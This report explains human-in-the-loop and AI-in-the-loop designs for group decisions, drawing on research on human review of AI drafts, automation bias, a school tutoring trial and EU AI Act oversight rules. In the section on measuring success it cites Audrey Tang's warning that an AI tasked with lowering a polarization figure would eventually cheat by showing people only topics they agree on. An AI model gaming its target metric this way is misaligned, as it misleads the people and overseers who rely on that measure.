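# Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop designs for collective decisions

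## What the two designs are and how to tell them apart

Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop designs are two ways of dividing work between people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In a human-in-the-loop design, the AI system produces the output or decision and a person supervises, corrects or approves it. In an AI-in-the-loop design, people run the process and make the decisions, and the AI system assists with parts of it. A hospital or a bank can use either design, and so can a group making a collective decision, such as a town consulting its residents about a road or a school deciding whether students may use chatbots for homework.

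The two designs differ in who has the authority to decide. They can look alike from outside, since both involve a person and a machine interacting. The labels are unreliable because researchers use "human in the loop" for opposite arrangements, so you have to look at how the work gets done to tell which design a school or government is using.

### The decision loop

The "loop" in both names comes from the study of control and does not require AI. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a technician regulating an industrial oven. The technician reads the temperature, judges whether it is right, turns the heat up or down and reads the temperature again. This is a loop because each adjustment changes the next reading. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) divides such a loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and describes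 how AI can enter one of these stages or take over all three. Models already make decisions on credit applications, for example. The makers of autonomous weapons want them to handle all three stages by identifying a target, deciding what to do and striking with no person involved.

A group's decision follows much the same course, but it helps to divide the loop into more stages: information, options, choice, action and feedback. Suppose a town has a dangerous street. Accident records and residents' complaints are the information. Somebody proposes three options: close the street to cars, narrow it, or leave it alone. The council or the residents choose one, and a road crew carries it out. A year later, new accident records provide feedback, and the town may reconsider its decision. Options and choice are separate stages because a town that votes freely on three bad proposals has less control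 than it appears to have.

Both AI and people can help at any of these points, which is why *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* objects to picturing the human in the loop as a fixed checkpoint. Reading the evidence, writing the proposals and giving final approval are different jobs, and a person who only gives final approval has a small part in the decision.

A collective decision is a choice made by or for a group whose members may disagree about facts or values. Disagreements about facts are sometimes easy to settle, as when two neighbours who dispute how many cars use their street count them. But a resident who wants quiet and a shopkeeper who wants passing trade may agree on the number of cars and still want different things, and there is no correct answer to check a machine's verdict against. Groups often deal with such disagreements through deliberation,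 a discussion in which people give reasons, listen to others and may change their minds before deciding together.

Nearly all of that work consists of talk and text, so large language models can help with it. These are AI systems trained on text that can read, summarise and write in ordinary language. Vote-counting software could help only with the choice, but a language model can help with every part of the loop, for example by sorting several thousand comments, proposing a compromise wording, or reminding people in a meeting that someone has not spoken.

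### Definitions from computer science

Human-in-the-loop designs began with people helping the machine. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning researchers have typically treated people as sources of labels or expert knowledge. In active learning, for instance, the model selects the unlabelled examples for which its predictions are least certain, and a person labels them. This lets the model improve with fewer labels. The person does not choose the examples and may never use the trained model.

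Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) reversed the phrase "human-in-the-loop", using "algorithm-in-the-loop" for settings where a model informs people and a person makes the final decision, as when a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Their short companion paper, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), explains that the older approach puts the algorithm at the centre and uses people to improve it, while the algorithm-in-the-loop approach puts people at the centre and uses algorithms to improve their decisions.

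Green and Chen's experiments show why the reversal is more than a change of wording. Participants recruited online read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss trial or be arrested again. Some also saw a model's estimate. When that estimate was higher than the participant's own would have been, it pulled the participant's judgment upward 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this, because the difference arose in how people used the score. The participants were laypeople, not judges, so the figure does not transfer to real courts, as Green and Chen acknowledge. But wherever a person makes the decision, it still seems right to study that person's decisions rather than the model alone.

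Three years later, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) made the same reversal the theme of its autumn conference. In the announcement, *AI in the Loop* (2022), Russ Altman, a bioengineer and one of the hosts, wanted humans to be in control by default and systems to be autonomous only rarely, under special circumstances.

Natarajan and colleagues give the fullest definitions, which they build on two examples. In the first, a system recommends videos, and a person can correct it, for example by marking a video as inappropriate. A malicious person can also feed it bad material. The system weighs this feedback along with everything else it computes and then picks the next video, so the person advises but the AI decides. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids to ease the pain of a patient who has a knee injury and also diabetes. An AI system points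 out the diabetes and suggests that the physician reconsider. The physician may reply that the pain is acute and comes first, or may realise that the patient never mentioned having diabetes and change the prescription.

Both systems take input from a person, update themselves and make suggestions. But the physician would treat the patient even without the software, so "the full system exists independent of the presence of AI", as the paper puts it. The video service would have no way to choose videos without its AI.

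Natarajan and colleagues say the designs differ in control, the source of bias, and evaluation. On control, a human-in-the-loop system is generally an autonomous agent that may request specific help from people. An AI-in-the-loop system intervenes in a decision that people were already making. The AI might give them a summary drawn from several sources, along with possible actions and the likely consequences of each.

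Bias enters the two systems in different ways. When the AI decides, bias can come from the historical data and expert knowledge used to build the model, or from prejudiced or dishonest advisers, so the system may have to estimate how far to trust each person. When people decide, flaws in the model still matter, but the way people interpret its output can also cause errors. For example, a physician may trust the software only when it agrees with the diagnosis they already have in mind. The paper therefore argues that AI-in-the-loop systems should above all be transparent and easy to interpret.

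How a system should be evaluated depends on whether the human or the AI controls the decision. Engineers usually score a model on accuracy, on precision (the share of its positive findings that are correct) and on recall (the share of true cases that it finds). These scores suit a system that decides by itself. When a physician decides, they are a poor guide to whether patients recover, because that depends on what the physician does with the model's advice. The paper also recommends ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component and see what changes, and calls them useful for human-in-the-loop systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop ones.

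Natarajan and colleagues class automated grading as human-in-the-loop and curriculum updates as AI-in-the-loop. In grading, the AI gives feedback on assignments by looking for common mistakes, such as bugs in a student's program, while the instructor sets the grading policy, gives advice and reviews uncertain cases. Setting the policy gives the instructor a good deal of power, but the AI grades the ordinary cases and the instructor sees mainly the exceptions. In curriculum updates, the AI analyses how students' learning has developed over time, and teachers use the analysis to adapt their lessons.

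The paper is a position piece and reports no experiment, so its definitions should be judged by how useful they are. At least one public-sector project has found them useful. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop as a model in which the AI works autonomously and passes exceptions and low-confidence cases to a person. Its own system follows the AI-in-the-loop model because planning decisions have legal and social consequences for which a human has to remain accountable. That human is a professional, though, like the physician, and the definition does not include the people who will live beside the new building.

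### AI in the loop of humanity

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until 2024 and now its cyber ambassador-at-large, applied the idea to civic life. In a talk on families and technology, Tang (2025) compared the human in the loop of AI to a hamster in a wheel. The hamster runs faster and faster, and perhaps it needs the exercise and feels great, but it has no control over where the wheel goes. Elsewhere, Tang proposes that people step out of the machine's loop and have "AI in the loop of humanity" instead. In a longer interview in *Democratization*, Tang (2026) describes AI used this way as infrastructure for human coordination that increases how much people can hear from one another.

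The hamster comparison is unfair to human oversight in general, because a person who can refuse to launch a missile has real control. It makes more sense for the software Tang mostly has in mind, which maximises a single measure such as engagement. Users of a social media feed supply clicks, and the system learns from them and picks what comes next, but nobody appointed those users to supervise it. The video recommender of Natarajan and colleagues is the same case, seen here from the viewer's side.

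The civic version puts a community in charge, rather than one physician with one patient. Tang speaks of AI "in the loop of communities", and a community has to find out what it wants before it can tell a machine. Communities already have loops, Tang observes, such as raising children and passing on what they know. An AI that joins one of these has to work at the community's speed, whereas people who try to keep up with the speed of AI will fail, in Tang's view.

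The aims also differ. In computer science, the AI is meant to make the human's decision more efficient or effective. Tang wants people to steer, and regards the usual argument over whether to accelerate AI or stop it as beside the point. On this view, a tool could help a community reach a good decision and still be a bad tool if it left the community less able to make the next one. In a lecture at Oxford in May, Tang (2026) borrowed a test for this from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute. A tool is complementary if the underlying ability persists or grows when someone takes the tool away, and competitive if the ability has withered. For example, a gym is complementary, but sending robots to lift the weights is competitive.

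Tang's main example is a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to reflect a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry, then under Tang, convened 447 people online to consider what to do about scam advertisements that used faked videos of famous people. They met at virtual tables of ten, where an AI system showed transcripts, summarised, limited interruptions and prompted quiet members to speak. The tables produced the proposals, and the members took a final vote on them. "The chatbots did not vote; the people did," Tang told the Oxford audience. This is the convener's own account, but it clearly illustrates a design in which AI assists the discussion and has no part in the decision.

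A community, unlike a physician, cannot take charge until somebody convenes it. A listener at Oxford raised this problem, pointing out that the framing of the questions and the categories behind a "representative" sample can themselves be political. Tang replied that in Taiwan academic institutions ran the method whoever was in power, and that a panel with opposing views wrote the briefing material, which the minister did not touch. Tang conceded that this becomes very difficult without such a trusted convener. So when a community is said to be in charge, it is usually because some institution has arranged it, and that arrangement needs checking along with the AI.

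### Why the labels conflict

Readers will soon find the same terms used differently in the wider literature. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, a survey of the Swiss public by Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), uses "human-in-the-loop" when the human keeps primary decision-making authority, and "human-on-the-loop" when the AI decides and a person supervises and can step in. Natarajan and colleagues would call the first AI-in-the-loop and the second human-in-the-loop. Neither usage is wrong, but a finding that the public favours "a human in the loop" is hard to interpret without the survey's definition. Baumann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their own analysis by describing four levels of control in plain words: human-only decisions, human decisions with AI assistance, AI decisions with possible human intervention, and fully autonomous AI decisions.

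Aerospace engineers use "human in the loop" in a stricter sense. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) say a human is in the loop only if the system takes no action without human approval. A human on the loop receives updates and gives guidance while the system acts independently, and a human out of the loop gives at most some initial instructions. This scheme sorts systems by when a person can stop them, which is useful for aircraft. It is less useful for a town or a school, because it counts a head teacher who approves every line of a machine-written policy as fully in the loop, along with one who writes the policy and has a machine check the spelling.

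Other authors stretch the term to cover almost any human involvement. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes human-in-the-loop systems as those where the AI supplies analysis and proposes solutions while humans make the final decision and the value judgments. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) places humans throughout the life of a system, where they set its requirements, train and evaluate it, take part in its decisions and can override it. All of these roles are worth having, but when one term covers them all, a buyer or a citizen can't tell from it which ones a given system has.

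*Humanwashing* (2026) is the harshest about these labels. It quotes a typical definition, that a human-in-the-loop system keeps human input "at some level", and judges it so vague as to be practically meaningless. It also argues that the loop metaphor is a poor guide to what a particular decision requires. That probably goes too far, since the metaphor does remind people that feedback exists and that a person might be missing from any of several parts of a decision. But the complaint about labels is fair. In this report, human-in-the-loop always means that the AI produces the result and a person checks it, and AI-in-the-loop always means that people run the process and decide. When someone else has labeled a system, it is safer to check who does what than to rely on the label.

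### Five questions to ask

The definitions above suggest five questions that an outsider can put to any process, without any knowledge of the software.

1. Who frames the question? Somebody decides that a matter is open and in what words. A group that receives the question "which of these three monitoring programs should we buy?" will find it awkward to answer "none". Narrowing a question is often necessary. When Taiwan held an online consultation about the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015, Tang recalls, asking what Uber should do in Taiwan was workable, while asking about the future of the gig economy would have been impossible. It is also a large power, and in an AI-in-the-loop design it lies with people whom the group can hold to account.

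2. Who produces the options? Machine-written options do not settle the matter by themselves. Natarajan and colleagues count it as AI-in-the-loop when a physician selects a treatment plan from candidates that an AI generated, and then tailors it. The thing to look for is whether people can add options of their own, combine them and throw them all out. Tang contrasts an ordinary opinion poll, where the pollster writes the possible answers, with Polis, an open-source consultation tool in which people agree or disagree with statements that other participants wrote.

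3. Who can decide otherwise? A formal right to say no is cheap to grant. Hobbs and Li describe what has to stand behind it in their field: actions slow enough for the human to know the state of the system, and time to evaluate each recommendation. A group needs the same, plus enough of the underlying material to see what the AI left out. Even then reviewers may wave through a machine's mistakes.

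4. Would the process survive removal of the AI? There is a weak and a strong version of this question. The weak version comes from the physician example, and the answer is yes if people could carry on tomorrow, perhaps more slowly, without the tool. Krakauer's version is stronger, because it concerns what people can still do after they have used the tool for some years. An assembly whose members have stopped reading the submissions, since a summary always arrives, might pass the weak version and fail the strong one.

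5. Whose success is measured? If the only figures are the model's accuracy and the hours saved, the process treats the AI's output as the product. Green and Chen would measure the human's decisions, and Tang would measure whether a community has become better able to care for itself. That last quantity has no obvious unit. In February Tang recommended that countries measure "polarization per minute" on social media, since what people measure improves. By May Tang was warning that a system with the job of lowering that number would eventually cheat, for example by showing people only the topics on which they already agree. The two remarks are compatible, as one can watch a number without making it a machine's target, but they show how hard it is to judge a tool by what it does for a group.

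The answers will often conflict, and adding them up into a score would make little sense. The questions about whether people can decide otherwise and whether the process can continue without the AI should weigh most, because the definitions depend on them. The other three help identify cases where people make the final decision but control very little else.

### A school writes its AI policy

Suppose a secondary school needs rules on when students may use AI for their work. In one version, the head asks a language model for a draft and pastes in the policies of two neighbouring schools as a guide. The model produces three pages, and the head corrects a date, softens a sentence about penalties, approves the text and sends it to staff and families.

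In the other version, the school invites comments from students, parents and teachers and receives about 400. A language model groups the comments by theme and keeps each one readable under its heading. An assembly of 24 people, drawn by lot from the same three groups, reads the themes, debates them over several evenings, writes a policy and votes on it. The head has promised in advance to adopt the policy the assembly passes unless that policy is illegal.

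| Question | Model drafts, head approves | Model groups comments, assembly writes and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question? | The head, in the instructions to the model | The school in its invitation, and then the assembly, which can widen the question |
| Who produces the options? | The model | The people who commented, and the assembly in its drafts |
| Who can decide otherwise? | The head | The assembly, by vote |
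| Would the process survive removal of the AI? | No, since the head would have nothing to approve | Yes, with some extra evenings of reading |
| Whose success is measured? | The draft's: how few corrections it needed and how much time it saved | The school's: whether people understand the policy, keep to it and can revise it |

The version with the head as approver is human-in-the-loop, even though the head has complete authority to reject the draft. Someone following Baumann and colleagues' usage might well call it a human decision with AI assistance, and the head would probably agree. Asking the second question shows why it is human-in-the-loop. If the draft treats AI mainly as a form of cheating, a head who is reading for errors might find none and never consider a policy of teaching students to use AI well, so that option would drop out without anyone rejecting it.

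Swapping the roles would not help the students much. If the head wrote every word and the model only tidied the grammar, the arrangement would be AI-in-the-loop by Natarajan and colleagues' definition, but students, parents and teachers would still have no say. The computer science definitions cover whether the AI is in a supporting role, which is separate from whether the group is in charge. Tang's version also requires the group to be in charge, and a collective decision needs both.

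The assembly can also switch to the other design without anyone announcing it. Suppose the members are tired and behind schedule on the last evening, so somebody suggests asking the model to turn their notes into a finished policy, and they pass the result after a quick look. The process still includes the lottery, the comments and the vote. But during its most important hour, the model wrote the text and the 24 members approved it, which is the head's job in the other version.

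### One design inside the other

That shift from writing to approving is possible because the designs do not exclude each other. Natarajan and colleagues write that the problems suited to each are typically "not separated but nested". Automation works best on well-defined tasks, and people are most necessary where the task is not yet defined or never can be. An AI can check under supervision whether two drugs interact badly, because that task is well understood, but a physician should lead general medical diagnosis, which is not. Similarly, in software engineering, a program can scan code for known weaknesses while engineers decide what to build. The narrow tasks within a field tend to be human-in-the-loop, while the broader process that contains them tends to be AI-in-the-loop.

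The school's assembly is an example of this nesting. The model groups the 400 comments, which is a fairly well-defined task, and two members of the assembly could read a sample, move any comments under the wrong heading and approve the rest. Taken alone, that step is human-in-the-loop. But people run the whole process around it, and the assembly can go back to the comments themselves if it distrusts the headings.

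Real projects can combine the two designs. ORBIS, supported by the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme, builds AI tools for citizens' deliberation and has worked with six pilot groups, in areas ranging from youth participation to European policymaking. Mariani, Sacco and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered AI for Democracy*, report that a moderator must validate all the content its AI generates, and they call this a human-in-the-loop model. The term is correct for that step, but the wider process also includes citizens who deliberate and organisations that helped to design the tools, which Mariani and colleagues call "democracy-in-the-loop". ORBIS would therefore look like a human-in-the-loop design to someone who saw only the moderator's screen, and like an AI-in-the-loop design to someone who saw only the citizens' meeting.

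Nesting can also run in the opposite direction, which is less welcome. Suppose the school already has a program that scans every essay, decides which ones a chatbot wrote and lowers their marks. The head convenes an assembly to choose how sensitive the program should be. Even if the members deliberate well and vote fairly, they are only adjusting a program that makes the decisions, unless they can also vote to switch it off.

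The five questions therefore need asking at each level, starting with the outermost, because the outer process determines how much harm a mistake at an inner level will do. If the model files six comments from deaf students under "technical problems" and the two checkers miss it, an assembly that has the original comments can still find them, and a deaf student who wrote one can object. A head who receives only a one-page summary has no such chance to catch the mistake.

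## How human review of AI output works and when it fails

Every human-in-the-loop design has a review step. An AI system drafts something, such as a message, a label or a policy, and a person sees the draft with some context, then approves, edits or rejects it before anyone acts on it. This is stricter than supervising a system that acts by itself, so it's a fair test of what human checking can do.

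A reviewer needs time to read the draft, information to compare it with, enough skill to recognise an error, and the authority to refuse. Reviewers often lack at least one of these. A department head who receives a one-page summary of 400 comments has the authority to refuse it but almost no information to check it against. A junior official may spot a mistake but have to justify every rejection to a manager who wants the backlog cleared. Even a reviewer with all four will miss some errors and introduce others.

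### A simple model of review

Suppose a share *e* of the drafts is wrong. The reviewer fixes a share *c* of the wrong drafts, and spoils a share *f* of the good ones by "correcting" something that was right. The errors that remain are the wrong drafts the reviewer missed plus the good drafts the reviewer spoiled:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer fixes 60% of the wrong drafts and spoils 2% of the good ones. If 100 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer fixes 60, misses 40, and spoils 18 of the 900 good drafts. That leaves 58 wrong, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. If a better AI system produces only 10 wrong drafts in 1,000, the same reviewer fixes 6 and misses 4 but spoils about 20 of the 990 good ones, so review raises the error rate from 1% to about 2.4%.

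Review reduces errors only when the error rate, *e*, is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 3.2% for this reviewer. At an error rate of 1%, review would help only if the reviewer spoiled fewer than about 6 of every 1,000 good drafts. So a review step that reduced errors when a school or council bought its software can add them as the software improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse.

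The model assumes that every draft is either right or wrong, that a fix corrects the draft, and that *c* and *f* stay the same when *e* changes. It also counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. A school might sensibly accept twenty clumsy edits if the reviewer reliably stops the one message in a thousand that could hurt a child.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reviewers accept wrong figures and reject correct ones. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures and knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82% of errors like a swapped digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding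 of the reporting rules to spot. One figure, for the company BlackBerry, was correct for a technical reason, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

So *c* depends heavily on the kind of error. In the illustration with a 10% error rate, a reviewer who catches 82% of errors lowers the rate to 3.6%, while one who catches 31% lowers it only to 8.7%. The errors that are hardest to see are also likely to matter most, since a misunderstood rule in a draft policy is more serious than a swapped digit.

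Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either, which gives some support to treating *c* as constant over ten tables, though a task that short is unlikely to show the effects of boredom.

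Attitudes mattered more. People who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors and were less accurate than sceptics. The person who championed an institution's software may therefore be the wrong one to check its output. The experiment had no group working without the AI's figures, so we can't tell whether checking them was better than reading the tables from scratch.

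### The LearnLM trial in UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a randomised trial in five UK secondary schools that looked more closely at review in ordinary use. Google's LearnLM team ran the trial with Eedi, whose mathematics platform the schools already used in lessons. The trial is evidence about reviewing drafts but not about how a group should make decisions, because in tutoring one student works on a question that has a correct answer, and there are no competing interests to settle.

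The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Students received help on the platform whenever they got the first question of a short unit wrong. For 91 students, the help was always a pre-written hint. For the other 74, it was a chat, and the platform chose at random for each session whether a human tutor would work alone or supervise LearnLM, a language model that Google had trained further for teaching. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers, and they worked in both roles. When supervising, they read every draft and edited or replaced it if necessary, approving it only when they were satisfied to send it as their own. The student's screen looked the same whether the tutor was working alone or supervising.

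The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they altered only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Of their edits, 44.3% concerned pace, because LearnLM tended to keep asking probing questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to leave. Another 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone.

The team measured whether students could correct their original mistake, whether they got any later question in the same unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. The last measure tests transfer, meaning whether what they had learned helped with a new topic. The table gives the estimated success rates with 95% credible intervals (ranges that are 95% likely to contain the true rate, given the team's statistical model).

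| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the original mistake | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Gets any later question in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Gets the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

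Supervised LearnLM and human tutors working alone were both much better than hints at getting students past the immediate mistake, and they performed about equally well. On transfer, students did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM sessions than after sessions with a human tutor alone, but the interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The team puts the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%. This is encouraging for a small trial, but it is based on only 328 LearnLM sessions and 376 human ones, and on a single question answered later the same day. Some tutors also said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM. If they used these when working alone, the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

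This trial can't show what supervision added, because no group of students used LearnLM without a supervisor. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts, and those changes might account for all of the advantage over human tutors or none of it. They might even have reduced it, since a tutor who lets a frustrated student go may be keeping that student's goodwill or cutting short some useful thinking. To find out, the team would have needed another group that received the model's messages unreviewed, but it had chosen supervision because of the risks to children. FutureEd's summary of the research concludes that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", which may be true but wasn't tested in this trial.

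The approval rate can't settle the matter either, because it rises both when drafts are good and when reviewers stop reading closely. After the trial, tutors rechecked the drafts they had changed and found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the team reports as 0.1% of all drafts. One draft, for example, gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another included the Chinese word for "triangle". Because the recheck left out drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, five is only the number of errors they caught. If they caught 60% of errors, LearnLM made about eight, and if they caught 10%, it made about fifty. Even fifty would be only 1.4% of the drafts, so the model was probably quite accurate, but the trial gives no estimate of *c*.

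Supervision also made sessions longer. In an informal simulation after the trial, six tutors handled chats while six others played the students. Supervised sessions averaged 5.1 minutes, against 3.9 minutes for a tutor working alone. But tutors could handle 3.5 supervised chats at once, compared with 2.3 of their own, so the team estimates that they could complete about 41 sessions an hour instead of 35. This gain comes entirely from dividing a tutor's attention among more students, which probably also makes errors easier to miss.

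Eedi calls these first findings "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, its announcement of a second trial with 1,525 students in ten schools. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student receives one kind of support throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised mathematics test. This should give a much better idea of whether the gains last. But tutors review every message in both AI groups, so the effect of supervision will remain unknown.

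*StudentBench* (2026) has the opposite gap, as it had no group in which a human tutor reviewed the AI's messages. It compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and found equivalent learning gains from the AI and human tutors. The AI tutors planned lessons and taught live from two prompts. A trial with both a supervised and an unsupervised AI group would answer the question these studies leave open.

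### Automation bias

The usual worry about reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omissions are especially hard to catch when reviewing text because nothing on the page shows that a point is missing. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a summary of a public consultation.

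Evidence that people defer to automated recommendations predates language models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which students doing a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, so professional training does not remove the problem.

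*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the cadets. However, the cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to notice a problem that the system had not raised.

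Much of the research may also overstate the risk of automation bias for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. The results of Beck and colleagues and of Green and Chen therefore may not apply directly to a teacher or a planner. Members of a citizens' assembly fall between the online workers and the experts, because they care about the result but may know little about the subject.

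The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task. Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. A head who wrote down what the school's policy ought to cover before opening the model's draft would be much more likely to notice that the draft never mentions teaching students to use AI well. This takes some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

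Over time, reviewing AI output may erode the skill that review requires. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that pathologists who mostly confirm an AI's diagnoses could become steadily less able to catch its mistakes, so hospitals have to maintain their expertise deliberately. The paper does not measure this effect, but if the argument is right, *c* would fall over the years even though reviewers kept the same job titles and the same right to refuse.

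### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. These figures are in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, a role close to that of a reviewer.

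The combination of people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The paper describes two experiments that show how this happens. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. In the first, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. In the second, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. For every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

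Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the findings might be out of date. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may be wrong.

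The comparison is also rather demanding, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the person or the AI had done better, while a school has to choose beforehand. Even so, the results count against the common assumption that adding a human check can only help. If an AI is clearly more accurate than the available reviewer, adding the reviewer will probably make the decisions less accurate, and human review would need some other justification.

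Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising, because results in the 2026 analysis were better where each handled different parts of a task. The 2024 paper had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few to conclude much. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 2026 finding is exploratory, since experiments with divided work may also differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that a group should first ask which parts of its work the AI does better, instead of having the AI do everything and then finding someone to check it.

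### What the law asks of human overseers

Governments have relied heavily on human review. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Canada required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Washington State allowed some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions had "meaningful human review". Green found two flaws. Most research suggested that people could not reliably provide the required oversight. By assuming that people could, the policies also made it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and then blame the front-line worker who had approved the result.

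Green proposes moving the check from individual cases to the institution. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. People would thus decide collectively whether to adopt the tool, and the individual reviewer would have a smaller job within a process they control. This would be slow, and a town council might struggle to find good evidence about its own reviewers. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, given how much these policies expect of the reviewer.

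Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, as classed by the Act, so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it. The article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

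These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Annex III date used to be 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed it in July 2026 for many systems, including ones used in education, employment and credit assessment.

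Knowing about automation bias is a weak protection against it, since a reviewer who knows about it may still have only 90 seconds for each essay. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The school or office that uses the system controls much of the context, since it sets the reviewer's workload and decides whether refusing a draft is welcome. Article 14 includes the essential authority to refuse, but it does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

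### Where review is worth having

Review is still useful, and it works best when the reviewer can see the errors and check them easily. A mathematics teacher, for example, notices at once that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is not 2. Review also makes sense when the reviewer is better at the task than the AI, as in the bird example, or when the AI makes so many mistakes that correcting them outweighs the few good drafts the reviewer spoils. An institution can estimate whether review helps by slipping some drafts with known errors, and some known to be correct, into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer fixes and how many they spoil.

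Another reason for review is that one person must answer for the result. A parent who objects to a tutor's message, or a resident who objects to a planning decision, needs somebody who can explain it and change it. An AI system can't take on that responsibility, even if it makes fewer mistakes. So a person may need to sign the decision even where the figures suggest that their edits do slightly more harm than good. It would then be sensible for them to edit less and spend their time on serious or disputed cases. The person who signs also needs real power to refuse. Otherwise they become like the front-line worker in Green's account, who takes the blame for a system they could not control.

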